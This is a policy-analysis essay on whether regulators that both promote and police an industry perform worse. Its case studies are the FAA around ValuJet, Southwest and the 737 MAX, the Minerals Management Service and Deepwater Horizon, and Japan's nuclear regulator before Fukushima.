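The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes US aviation safety rules, certifies airlines, pilots and aircraft designs, and runs air traffic control. For its first 38 years it also had an explicit legal duty to help aviation grow. After a crash in 1996, Congress reworded that duty but kept the safety work within the FAA, whereas in 1974 it had moved nuclear safety to a new agency. Comparing the FAA's record before and after 1996 therefore gives some idea of the effect of rewording a legal duty without creating a new organisation.

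The promotion duty came from the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which listed five matters that the agency's administrator had to consider as being in the public interest. The first was regulating air commerce so as to "best promote its development and safety" and meet the needs of national defence. The second was the "promotion, encouragement, and development of civil aeronautics". The others concerned airspace, research and air traffic control. The list did not rank safety above growth. The Act also gave a single administrator authority over everything the agency did, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had five commissioners who had to vote. The Act required the administrator to consider growth but did not set a growth target, which would have been a stronger duty.

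### ValuJet Flight 592

ValuJet, a low-fare airline that opened in October 1993, expanded very fast and paid outside companies to do its heavy maintenance. On 11 May 1996 one of its jets crashed in the Florida Everglades about ten minutes after leaving Miami, killing all 110 people on board. A fire had started in the cargo hold, which contained chemical oxygen generators, canisters that supply passengers' emergency masks and become very hot when activated. SabreTech, a maintenance contractor, had shipped them without safety caps or proper labels.

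The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that investigates accidents. In its report on the crash, *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), the NTSB blamed SabreTech for the packing, ValuJet for failing to supervise SabreTech, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. It listed the FAA's poor monitoring of ValuJet's maintenance as a contributing factor.

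FAA inspectors carried out 1,471 maintenance-related inspections of ValuJet between October 1993 and the crash. But they concentrated on the airline itself, and neither the regional nor the national special inspection covered its heavy maintenance contractors. The inspector in charge of ValuJet's maintenance visited SabreTech once and left after two or three hours because of a problem at another contractor. The FAA had a separate inspector for SabreTech, who was also responsible for 30 other companies.

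The FAA's Atlanta office, which supervised ValuJet, knew it was short-staffed. Its manager asked for more inspectors, but the regional office refused because a staffing model showed that Atlanta had enough and perhaps too many. The model did not account for how fast an airline was growing. By late 1995 ValuJet was training about 40 pilots a month, and the FAA's operations inspector had one assistant, who spent nearly all his time on the pilots' flight checks. The inspector later testified that he had "no right" to ask ValuJet to slow down, because it was doing everything the rules required.

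Information also got lost at headquarters. On 14 February 1996 the FAA's maintenance division finished a review that counted 46 violations by ValuJet since 1993 and recommended considering whether to make the airline requalify for its certificate from scratch. Neither the Atlanta office nor ValuJet saw the review before the crash. The division's manager said he had given a copy to the deputy director of flight standards, who testified that he had known nothing about it. The Atlanta office still began a 120-day special inspection on 22 February, and a week later it stopped ValuJet from adding aircraft or destinations. The NTSB approved of this step but thought it came too late.

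The FAA had also known of five earlier fires started by oxygen generators, the first in 1986. It had only about 13 staff dedicated to hazardous materials, and most inspections were done by security inspectors who spent 3 or 4% of their time on the subject. Hazardous materials inspections fell from 7,593 in 1993 to 3,073 in 1995. The official in charge attributed this to staff cuts and growing demands for airport security. One protective task had displaced another, as it had when the AEC neglected the theft of bomb-grade material.

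None of the NTSB's findings on the oversight of ValuJet mentions the promotion duty, and an agency with only a safety duty could have made all of these mistakes. The promotion duty more plausibly influenced the FAA's decision not to adopt a cargo-hold rule. The NTSB had asked for the rule after a cargo fire in 1988, but the FAA declined because it judged that the cost outweighed the benefit. An agency that is supposed to help airlines grow may give their costs more weight. But US regulators with no promotion duty also have to weigh costs against benefits, so the refusal is weak evidence that the promotion duty affected the FAA's decision.

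### How the crash became an argument about the mandate

After the crash, Federico Peña, the transportation secretary, and David Hinson, the head of the FAA, insisted that ValuJet was safe. On 17 June the FAA grounded the airline for "serious deficiencies" in its maintenance, which embarrassed both men, according to Government Executive's *ValuJet Crash Claims More Victims* (1996). The next day Anthony Broderick, the FAA's head of regulation and certification, announced his resignation. One reason he gave was that Hinson was considering separating certification from inspection, which Broderick had run jointly.

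Peña also asked Congress that day to give the FAA "a single primary mission: safety". His own department had enthusiastically promoted airlines like ValuJet. The Christian Science Monitor's *A Call for FAA to Change, From Ground Up* described a speech on 23 April, less than three weeks before the crash, in which Peña said the department had certified 39 new jet airlines since early 1993 and had an office to help applicants through the process. Hinson had run Midway, a low-cost start-up airline. John Strong, a business professor who had co-written a book on air crashes, said people in Washington were asking whether Hinson had "bent over backwards" for new airlines.

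Some members of Congress thought the mandate was a distraction. At a hearing on 25 June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Aviation Safety*, 1996), Bud Shuster, chairman of the House transportation committee, called Peña's proposal a "red herring", arguing that the law already made safety the FAA's main mission. The list in the 1958 Act does not support him, although other parts of the law required airlines to meet a very high standard of safety. Shuster wanted instead to make the FAA independent of the Department of Transportation and free up more money for inspectors. He also suspected that politics had influenced the decision to ground ValuJet, which came after a meeting at the White House.

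James Oberstar, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the February review had not reached Broderick or Hinson. He also pointed out that at least 13 of the 34 incidents the FAA cited when it grounded ValuJet had happened before the crash. Both criticisms concern how the FAA handled information, a problem that new wording in its statute would not fix.

Peña's speech and Hinson's background show that senior officials wanted low-fare airlines to succeed, but not that anyone asked inspectors to be lenient with ValuJet or that any inspector was lenient to help it grow. The ValuJet investigation produced no statement like the one from the AEC commissioner who did not want to delay the Fermi reactor. The growth that the department encouraged made the inspectors' work harder, but it would have done so even if one agency had encouraged new airlines and another had inspected them.

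### Section 401 and the text it replaced

Congress passed the change that autumn as section 401 of the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*, under the heading "Elimination of dual mandate". By then the 1958 list had moved, with slightly different wording, to section 40101(d) of Title 49 of the US Code. A separate duty to encourage aviation was in section 40104.

| Subject | Before October 1996 | After October 1996 |
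|---|---|---|
| Rank of safety | Not ranked in the FAA's list | Safety and security are "the highest priorities in air commerce" |
| Purpose of regulating air commerce | To promote its development and safety, and meet defence needs | To promote safety and meet defence needs |
| Civil aeronautics | "promoting, encouraging, and developing" it | "encouraging and developing" it, "including new aviation technology" |
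| Separate duty in section 40104 | To encourage the development of civil aeronautics and air commerce | To encourage the development of civil aeronautics and the safety of air commerce |

The first two changes matter most. If growth and safety conflict, an official can now point to a statute that puts safety first, and the FAA no longer has to regulate airlines with their development in mind. The third change is close to cosmetic, since it is hard to encourage and develop an industry without promoting it. The change also added new technology to the list of things to encourage, and the new heading of section 40104 still began with the words "Promotion of civil aeronautics".

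The House bill would also have removed the promotion language from section 40104, but the negotiators chose the Senate's milder version. They explained in their report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* (1996), that they did not intend to require "any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions". They wanted to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict between promotion and safety.

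Supporters made larger claims for the change. One senator, quoted in the Congressional Record, argued that the law had directed the FAA to promote air commerce "but keep an eye on safety as well", and that the bill would make safety paramount. Yet when the Senate took up the final bill on 2 October, Ted Stevens of Alaska praised Hinson for creating an FAA that "wants and understands growth in the industry", according to the Congressional Record's *Federal Aviation Administration* (1996). Stevens evidently thought this attitude would still be acceptable under the bill.

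The Act also left the transportation secretary's duties unchanged. Under *49 U.S.C. § 40101*, the secretary must still consider "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics" and a viable, privately owned airline industry when regulating the business side of air travel. The secretary must also consider encouraging new airlines to enter the market, the policy critics blamed for ValuJet's rapid growth. The FAA is still part of the secretary's department, but the 1996 Act gave it more freedom from the department in writing rules, hiring staff and buying equipment. That freedom may have done more to separate promotion from safety than section 401 did.

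The FAA still has a combined mandate because Congress did not remove its duty to encourage aviation. As former FAA inspector Martha Lunken writes in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*, Congress removed the language about "promoting" aviation and added more about safety.

### Southwest and the airline as customer

In 2003, seven years after Congress had put safety first, the FAA was still describing the companies it regulated as its customers. Under its new Customer Service Initiative, an airline that disliked an inspector's decision could ask the inspector's managers to review it. Such reviews can be fair, since inspectors make mistakes and different offices may read the same rule differently.

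In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 aircraft. The rules did not allow those aircraft to carry passengers until they were inspected, but the FAA's supervising maintenance inspector let them keep flying, and they made 1,451 more flights in about nine days. Southwest then found cracks in several of them. Two other FAA inspectors, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, who had been raising concerns about the airline's maintenance, took the case to Congress.

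At a House hearing in April 2008, the Transportation Department's inspector general testified that the FAA office had developed an "overly collaborative" relationship with Southwest. The airline's manager for dealings with the FAA had been an inspector in that office. This looks like regulatory capture, and the personal connection explains it better than a phrase in the statute does. Headquarters had also made it harder for the other inspectors to object, because a complaint from Southwest could count against them.

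The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. The agency also began checking other airlines much more strictly. In April 2008 American Airlines cancelled more than 3,000 flights to re-inspect wiring, and some people in the industry thought the FAA was overreacting to criticism. The FAA's statute had not changed since March 2007, so pressure from Congress and the press probably caused the stricter checks. The FAA later said that the travelling public was its real customer.

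### Boeing's own inspectors and the 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, and Congress has long allowed it to delegate much of the work to the manufacturers' own employees. The FAA used to appoint these people one by one. Under a system it created in 2005 and extended to Boeing in 2009, the company chose them and ran the unit they worked in. A Boeing engineer could therefore decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether a Boeing design met the safety rules, while Boeing's managers controlled the engineer's career and wanted the aircraft finished on time. This conflict of duties inside the manufacturer would exist even if the FAA had no duty to promote aviation.

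The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful late in development. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not.

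After its own investigation, the House transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS, and that the Boeing staff who did the FAA's work had conflicts of interest. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected in two disputes unrelated to MCAS, one over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris and the other over lightning protection on the 787. After the first MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it wasn't fixed, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

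The failure has several other explanations, the most important of which is deception. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the FAA group responsible for pilot training. A company can also mislead a regulator whose only duty is safety. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had too few specialists overseeing Boeing. Congress had also pressed the FAA for years to delegate more, most recently in a law signed just over three weeks before the Lion Air crash. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation in January 2020, arguing that it lets the FAA use expertise it could not hire.

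The two overruled decisions are harder to explain by deception or a lack of staff, because FAA specialists understood the problems and said so. Managers may have sided with Boeing because they still saw helping the industry as part of their job, or because they worked with the company every day. Specialists at the AEC had just as little power in the dispute over emergency cooling.

### The 2020 certification reform

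In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but changed who controls the delegated staff. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer chooses for the work and give them an FAA adviser they can contact directly. Managers who interfere with the delegated staff's decisions face fines. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can affect flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also review important assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the related checks. These measures impose a form of internal separation on private companies.

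The results so far are mixed. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's workers had not refitted four bolts. Nobody died. The accident did not directly test the new rules on design, because it involved factory work, but the NTSB concluded in 2025 that the FAA's ineffective oversight of Boeing's factory had contributed to it. In February 2024 an expert panel required by the 2020 Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made retaliation against the unit's members harder, though still possible.

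In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing. Among other things, it alleged that an employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX that the member had decided did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The 2020 Act was supposed to prevent the kind of pressure alleged here. But the member had judged the aircraft honestly, and the FAA found out and acted.

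Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA had taken this work back in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. Boeing and the FAA would now do it in alternate weeks, which the agency said would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production. In October the FAA also raised its limit on MAX production from 38 aircraft a month, set after the Alaska Airlines accident, to 42. By then it had a new administrator, Bryan Bedford, who, like Hinson, came from the industry the agency regulates. He had run the regional carrier Republic Airways.

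### What the accident record can show

Flying in the United States became much safer while the FAA had its original promotion duty. Jets replaced less reliable piston-engined airliners, and better radar and cockpit warnings followed. Shuster told the 1996 hearing that the country had half the world's air traffic but only 8% of the deaths. The improvement continued after 1996. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry, estimated that the risk of dying on a US airline flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. After a commuter aircraft crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people, US airlines went almost 16 years without another major fatal crash. The next came in January 2025, when an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, killing 67.

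This record is strong evidence that a regulator with a combined mandate can still be effective. It also offers little reason to credit section 401 for the improvement, because the risk was falling long before the section was enacted. Much of the later progress came from airlines voluntarily sharing safety data with the FAA, which depends on the kind of cooperation that went too far at Southwest.

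Aviation may also be an unusually easy industry to combine the two duties in. A crash is public and frightens customers, so an agency that wants people to fly has a strong reason to prevent one. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, safety work competes with promotion for time but also helps it. The incentive is weaker for faults that may take years to cause an accident. US accident figures can also miss serious regulatory failures. They exclude the two MAX crashes because both airlines were foreign, although the FAA had certified the aircraft.

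### The commercial space office

Congress has never tried to remove the combined mandate of the FAA's Office of Commercial Space Transportation, which licenses private rocket launches and re-entries. The office began in the Transportation Department in 1984 and moved to the FAA in 1995. Its statute requires the government both to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" commercial launches and to protect public health and safety. The safety duty mainly covers people on the ground and in other aircraft. Since 2004 Congress has largely barred the FAA from making rules to protect the people on board, so that a young industry could experiment. In 2024 it extended that ban to January 2028.

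In 2006, Congress's auditors found no evidence of a conflict between the two duties but warned that one could develop as more people paid to fly. The clearest warning sign came after Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight over California in October 2014, killing its co-pilot. He had unlocked a movable part of the tail too early, and the design did not protect against that mistake. The NTSB found that pressure to approve permits within 120 days had interfered with the FAA's review. The FAA had also waived a requirement to analyse the hazards of human error after the company's own analysis fell short.

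The 120-day statutory limit suits the office's promotion duty, although a regulator with only safety duties could have one too. The limit creates the same multitask problem as the NRC's new licensing deadlines. In the office's favour, no licensed launch is known to have killed an uninvolved member of the public.

The pressure to approve launches has since grown. In January 2025 SpaceX's Starship broke up over the Caribbean, and airliners had to divert around the debris. The FAA required an investigation, as it did after another Starship broke up in March. In May it approved up to 25 Starship launches a year from Texas, five times the previous limit. In an executive order that August, President Trump set a goal of substantially increasing commercial launches by 2030. He told the transportation secretary to eliminate or speed up environmental reviews for launch licences, and to create a post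 in the department for an adviser on innovation and deregulation in commercial space.

At the start of 2026, the space office still had both duties in its statute, and promotion had much stronger political backing. An airline inspector who wants to delay an approval can cite the 1996 Act, which makes safety the highest priority. The space office's staff can refuse a launch that endangers the public, but their statute does not rank the two duties so clearly.

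## Offshore drilling and the Minerals Management Service

From 1982 to 2010, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an agency in the US Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected what they owed the government, and regulated the safety of their drilling. Federal law gave it a combined mandate to pursue the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil and gas while protecting people and the environment. Collecting revenue is not promotion in itself, but it gave MMS another reason to favor drilling, because companies pay royalties only on the oil and gas they produce.

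Time magazine reported in 2010 that MMS brought in $13 billion a year, more than any other federal agency except the Internal Revenue Service. Most of its roughly 1,600 staff worked in either Offshore Energy, which handled both leasing and safety, or Revenue Management, which collected payments from onshore and offshore leases. The figures below come from Carrigan, whose *Structured to Fail?* includes a long case study of MMS, and the budget changes are adjusted for inflation.

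| | Offshore Energy | Revenue Management |
|---|---|---|
| Main base | Louisiana | Colorado |
| Staff in 1983 | Nearly 1,100 | 466 |
| Staff in 1997 | 853 | 691 |
| Budget | Fell 38% from 1983 to 1997, then rose 34% by 2009 | Rose almost 50% from 1983 to 2002, then fell |

The budget of the safety programme within Offshore Energy had fallen 24% by 1997 and had roughly recovered by 2009. By then much of the industry had moved into far deeper water, where it is much harder to regain control of a well.

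### What the investigators concluded

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling the Macondo well for BP in water about a mile deep, exploded off Louisiana. Eleven workers died, and an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before BP capped the well in July.

President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which reported in January 2011. It traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It listed nine decisions that made the well more dangerous, at least seven of which saved time. MMS had approved one of the nine, a plan to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the seabed.

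The commission also blamed the way the government had organised MMS, concluding that mixing the three jobs "led inevitably to internal tensions and a confusion of goals" and made the agency easier for outsiders to pressure. Politicians wanted lease revenue and companies wanted quick permits, and their combined pressure often led MMS to favour development over safety. The commission also blamed, among other things, a chronic shortage of money and too few technical experts.

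Two of its examples concern safety rules that MMS proposed but then delayed or dropped. Under several administrations, MMS tried to require companies to run a documented system for managing safety, but it gave way to industry opposition and adopted the rule only in September 2010. It also proposed that companies report more about their accidents, but dropped the idea when the White House budget office agreed with the industry that it would cost too much. A regulator with only a safety duty could also have been overruled by the budget office. The first example is harder to interpret, because MMS itself backed down.

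Interior's inspector general found signs of regulatory capture. Inspectors in the Lake Charles office in Louisiana had accepted meals, sports tickets, and hunting and fishing trips from offshore companies. One employee said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected. The gifts had stopped by 2007. A more notorious report from 2008 described gifts and sexual relationships between oil company employees and MMS staff, but those staff worked in Revenue Management and did not inspect rigs.

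Complaints from MMS's environmental scientists bear more directly on the combined mandate. Some told the New York Times that managers routinely overruled them when their studies pointed to risks from drilling. *Why Agencies Fail*, a political scientist's blog post, relays the newspaper's explanation that the lead engineer in field operations had the legal authority to approve drilling plans, so scientists who wanted changes had to go through that engineer.

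The law also gave MMS only 30 days to review an exploration plan, and Obama said the agency had continually waived environmental reviews as a result. The Union of Concerned Scientists disputed this excuse, citing a 2008 lawsuit which established that the 30 days began only when MMS decided a plan was complete, so the agency had more time than it used.

Honigsberg (2011) went further than the commission in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, tracing the disaster to the 1982 decision to give MMS conflicting jobs.

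### Carrigan's rival reading

Carrigan first explains why the jobs were combined. Before 1982, the Bureau of Land Management sold offshore leases, while the US Geological Survey supervised them and collected the royalties. The two agencies argued over jurisdiction, and applications piled up. Some companies took oil without reporting it, and an independent commission found that poor royalty collection was costing the government several hundred million dollars a year. When Interior Secretary James Watt moved the work to MMS, a House committee supported him, complaining that the old division had often caused "neglect, duplication, and turf wars".

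Revenue collection seems to have had little influence on safety. In September 2008, Louisiana had 69% of the agency's engineers and investigators but only 0.4% of its accounting and budget staff. The computer systems of Offshore Energy, which handled safety, and Revenue Management were not fully linked. When companies sent Offshore Energy corrected production figures, it did not pass them on to the people who checked royalties. If anything, the safety division was hindering revenue collection. The two divisions also seem to have competed for money. Until 1997, each extra dollar for Revenue Management was associated with about two dollars less for Offshore Energy.

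Critics had emphasized that MMS could keep some of its lease income. Carrigan replies that this money came from rent on leases that were not yet producing oil, so approving more wells would have reduced it. Congress also fixed the amount in advance, and in 1998 MMS expected to give $27 million of the extra rent to the Treasury. Offshore Energy's budget had been falling for most of the previous 15 years and began to recover once Congress let it use this money for its ordinary work.

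He also points out that MMS was in trouble much more often over revenue than over safety. From 1986 to 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, wrote 34 reports mainly about its revenue work and seven mainly about Offshore Energy. He reasons that if MMS had been sacrificing safety to revenue, it should have been collecting revenue well. This is the weakest part of his case, because an agency can neglect one job and still do the other badly. Auditors can also find missing royalties in the accounts, whereas weak oversight of wells may stay hidden until there is a blowout.

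Offshore Energy, however, handled both leasing and safety. The same environmental study might inform a lease sale and a safety decision, and Interior itself described the two functions as "tightly interconnected". Carrigan accepts that their goals may have conflicted, but argues that safety lost out because Congress, successive presidents and the public wanted more oil.

The timing supports him. MMS had the same basic structure throughout, but the priorities of Congress changed in the mid-1990s.

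| | First half of MMS's life | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Safety budget, average yearly change | −2.1% (1983–96) | +2.3% (1996–2009) |
| Leasing and environmental budget, average yearly change | −5.8% (1983–96) | +3.7% (1996–2009) |
| Congressional hearings with substantial discussion of offshore regulation | 22 (1982–95) | 1 (1996–2009) |

In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deepwater leases. The average depth of oil production in the Gulf of Mexico had been increasing by less than four feet a month, but over the next five years it increased by almost 18 feet a month. In 2006 Congress ordered MMS to offer 8.3 million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. Public opinion shifted in the same direction, according to polls cited in *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan's later study of the MMS breakup. In 1990 Americans put the environment ahead of economic growth by nearly four to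 one, but by early 2010 growth led by 15 percentage points.

The government also approved of MMS's friendliness towards oil companies. In 1997 MMS won an award from the vice president's office, partly for its efforts to become "customer focused", six years before the FAA started treating airlines as customers. Some of the cooperation was practical, since neither MMS nor the companies knew how to drill safely in very deep water and they worked on the technology together. The spill record also looked good. Offshore operations spilled about 10,000 barrels from 1992 to 1997, compared with almost 380,000 from 1965 to 1970. Less than three weeks before the explosion, Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills".

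Carrigan therefore doubts that a single-purpose regulator would have acted very differently. He suggests that politicians would have accused it of being a rogue agency if it had resisted.

### How far the official account survives

Carrigan's argument about revenue is convincing, because inspectors in Louisiana had little to do with the accountants in Colorado and no obvious reason to help them. Carrigan concedes that the few officials in charge of both divisions may have felt a conflict, but most of the evidence against MMS concerns lower-ranking staff.

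Carrigan is less convincing about leasing and safety. Political pressure and a combined mandate are compatible explanations if the mandate exposed safety work to the pressure. When Congress demanded 8.3 million acres of leases in a year, the head of Offshore Energy had to deliver them and was also responsible for safety. A separate safety chief would have had no lease sales to deliver, and could have told Congress that inspections were not keeping up. The commission made a similar point when it wrote that the mixture of jobs exposed MMS to outside pressure. Carrigan allows that a split could help if it protected safety officials in this way.

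His evidence also cannot fully explain why an official approved a particular drilling plan. Budgets, laws and hearings show what Congress wanted. The scientists' complaints come closer to explaining approvals, but he treats them mainly as a consequence of political pressure. As he acknowledges, the low number of spills doesn't show that MMS was doing its job either, because a regulator can neglect a rare kind of disaster for decades before one happens.

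### The split into three bodies

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced on 19 May 2010, while the well was still leaking, that he would divide MMS. Revenue Management moved almost intact into a new Office of Natural Resources Revenue that October, under a different assistant secretary. Separating leasing from safety took until October 2011 because the two functions shared so much work. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management then took over leasing and environmental review, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement took over inspections and enforcement.

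The National Commission considered this an improvement but recommended further changes. It called for an independent safety agency within Interior, with its own statute and led by an engineer or other technical expert whom the president would appoint for five or six years. It also wanted oil companies to pay for their own regulation. At the time, their inspection fees came to about $10 million a year, or 3% of the regulator's budget. It urged Congress to make the new structure permanent by law. Salazar had created the bureaus by order, so a later secretary could merge them the same way.

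Carrigan judged that the split had changed little about how staff worked together, and called it largely symbolic. He saw some merit in that, because public opinion soon moved back towards drilling and the reform had not committed the government to a policy that people no longer wanted. This is an odd defence of a safety reform, since one reason to give a safety regulator some independence is to keep it working after the public has lost interest.

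### What auditors found in the safety bureau

The offshore regulator still had problems years after the separation. In 2012 GAO reported that Interior was still struggling to hire, train and keep staff, and had trouble with the computer systems it used to review drilling plans. In 2016 GAO found in *Interior’s Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement Restructuring* that the safety bureau had not fixed weaknesses in investigation, environmental compliance and enforcement that investigators had identified after the disaster. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO* (2016), the bureau was still investigating accidents under policies from before 2010.

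The agency also lacked criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. Petroleum News reported that it had reversed the reporting line for environmental compliance without considering whether environmental concerns would then get enough weight. The agency had no leasing duty, but it still failed to keep its own functions separate.

In 2017 GAO added the restructuring of offshore oversight to its list of government programmes at high risk of failure. It blamed the bureau's leaders for repeatedly missing deadlines. A GAO official also told Congress that headquarters had designed a new inspection system with consultants and had not made proper use of its field staff's experience (Oil & Gas Journal, *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*). But a much more favourable assessment from the National Academy of Public Administration came out the same month as one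 of GAO's critical reports (Bailey 2017, *Differing views on BSEE performance*).

According to 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*, GAO later judged that the bureau had met all the criteria for restructuring, after a programme of more than 180 actions under its director, Scott Angelle. The bureau was separate from leasing both when it failed these audits and when it passed, so its management probably mattered more than the split. The split may still have added to the early trouble, because Interior was setting up new organisations and trying to fix their work at the same time.

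### The 2026 merger

On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, that reunited the leasing and safety bureaus under one director. The revenue office stays separate to avoid conflicts of interest.

The main argument for the merger is efficiency. According to the order, the two bureaus had duplicate executives, computer systems and support staff, and spent too much effort coordinating with each other. Together they oversee nearly 2,000 leases and about 1,300 offshore structures. Burgum's department also expects a single bureau to consider safety at every stage, from leasing to the removal of old platforms. Carrigan had warned in 2012 that dividing this work might bring back the coordination problems of the years before MMS. But the order also justifies the merger on grounds closer to promotion, stating that it will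 help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities.

Interior's order gives a selective account of the disaster. It cites reviews that found the root causes in the companies' operational failures, not in the organisation of MMS. The National Commission also blamed the companies for the blowout, but it faulted the mixture of duties at MMS as well and recommended separating them. The order also makes an odd choice about which duties to keep apart. On Carrigan's evidence, revenue and safety staff hardly affected each other, and any serious conflict was between leasing and safety. Leasing and safety are also the two jobs that most need to coordinate, so merging them offers the largest savings but also the largest risk.

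Former investigators have warned that the merger could harm safety and environmental oversight (Stevenson's *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026)). Two days before Burgum signed the order, senior Democrats asked GAO to examine whether the merger would undermine the reforms made after 2010 (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026)). The Department of the Interior replies that those reforms, including stricter standards for well control, are now in regulations that remain in force. But regulations can change, and the department has since proposed loosening a 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic, a proposal it described as consistent with the merger order.

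The new agency also has fewer people. The two bureaus had 1,500 full-time staff under President Biden and about 1,000 in 2026, according to Saving Seafood (2026), a fishing industry news site. Northey and Stevenson (2026) report in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* that the administration wants further cuts while giving the agency a larger leasing programme and a new seabed mining industry to oversee. If inspections get worse, it will be hard to tell whether the merger or the loss of a third of the staff is responsible.

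Much depends on the agency's internal structure, which the order leaves open. The director has until April 2027 to settle it, including "clear internal lines of authority" for safety and environmental enforcement. A strong safety division with its own chief would give the agency more internal separation than Offshore Energy had, but that chief would still answer to a director who is also responsible for leasing.

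## Japan's nuclear regulator and Britain's agriculture ministry

Japan and Britain each made one ministry responsible both for helping an industry and for protecting the public from it. Japan's parliamentary inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident concluded in 2012 that regulators had served the companies they oversaw. Britain's inquiry into bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease") concluded in 2000 that the agriculture ministry had not made a policy of favouring farmers over consumers. Although the inquiries reached different conclusions, both countries moved the safety work to a new body.

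### A safety agency inside the energy ministry

Japan set up the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in 2001, after an accident at a nuclear fuel plant killed two workers. NISA was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which was also responsible for expanding nuclear power. A Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office checked NISA's reviews but could only advise. METI's minister held the power to license reactors.

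METI moved its officials to new posts every two or three years, so the same person could regulate reactors in one job and promote them in the next. Nobuaki Terasaka, who led NISA in March 2011, had studied economics. On the night of the accident he left the prime minister's office and sent a deputy with technical training in his place. He later told the parliamentary inquiry that he did this because he was an administrator.

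This rotation probably did harm in two ways. Officials who delayed a reactor might soon be working for the colleagues whose plans they had upset, which is the sort of career incentive that Tirole describes. They also had little time to learn the subject, so they had to rely on the utilities' engineers. Retirement jobs gave officials another reason to stay on good terms with the companies. The head of METI's energy agency left in 2010 and a few months later became an adviser to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima plant.

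NISA sometimes did promotional work. In 2011 Chubu Electric disclosed that NISA had asked it to arrange for local people to ask favourable questions at a 2007 public forum about plutonium fuel at its Hamaoka plant. In 2006 NISA had urged the Nuclear Safety Commission to drop a plan for larger emergency zones around reactors, partly because it might make people more anxious about nuclear power. Industry capture could explain the first request, but the second is more like a ministry protecting its own policy.

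NISA was sometimes strict. After TEPCO admitted in 2002 that it had falsified inspection records, safety checks kept all 17 of its reactors out of service for a time in spring 2003. But an engineer had reported the falsification in 2000, and officials had given his name to TEPCO.

### Warnings before the tsunami

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The tsunami that followed, about 14 metres high, flooded most of the emergency generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Regulators had known for years that a large tsunami or a long blackout was possible.

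| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–93 | The Nuclear Safety Commission reviewed its guidance that plants need not plan for a long loss of all power | It kept the guidance and asked the utilities to help write the justification |
| 2002 | A government panel said that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off north-east Japan, including off Fukushima | NISA asked TEPCO for a calculation, TEPCO objected, and NISA let the matter drop |
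| 2006 | A study group that included NISA and TEPCO found that a wave higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power | NISA told the utilities to consider the problem but did not order any changes |
| 2006 and 2008 | US officials told NISA about the portable equipment that American plants had to keep for cooling reactors after a terrorist attack | NISA did not pass the information to the utilities |
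| 2008 | TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site | TEPCO asked an engineering society to study the method and told NISA the result on 7 March 2011 |
| 2009 | A geologist told a NISA panel that a huge tsunami had struck the region in the year 869 | NISA left the question for a later review |

The decision on blackouts weakens the argument that NISA's place in METI was to blame, because the Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside the ministry, made that decision before NISA existed. The commission's staff at the time did come from the Science and Technology Agency, which promoted nuclear research. But asking companies to justify the lack of a rule looks mostly like capture, or regulators' inability to do the analysis themselves.

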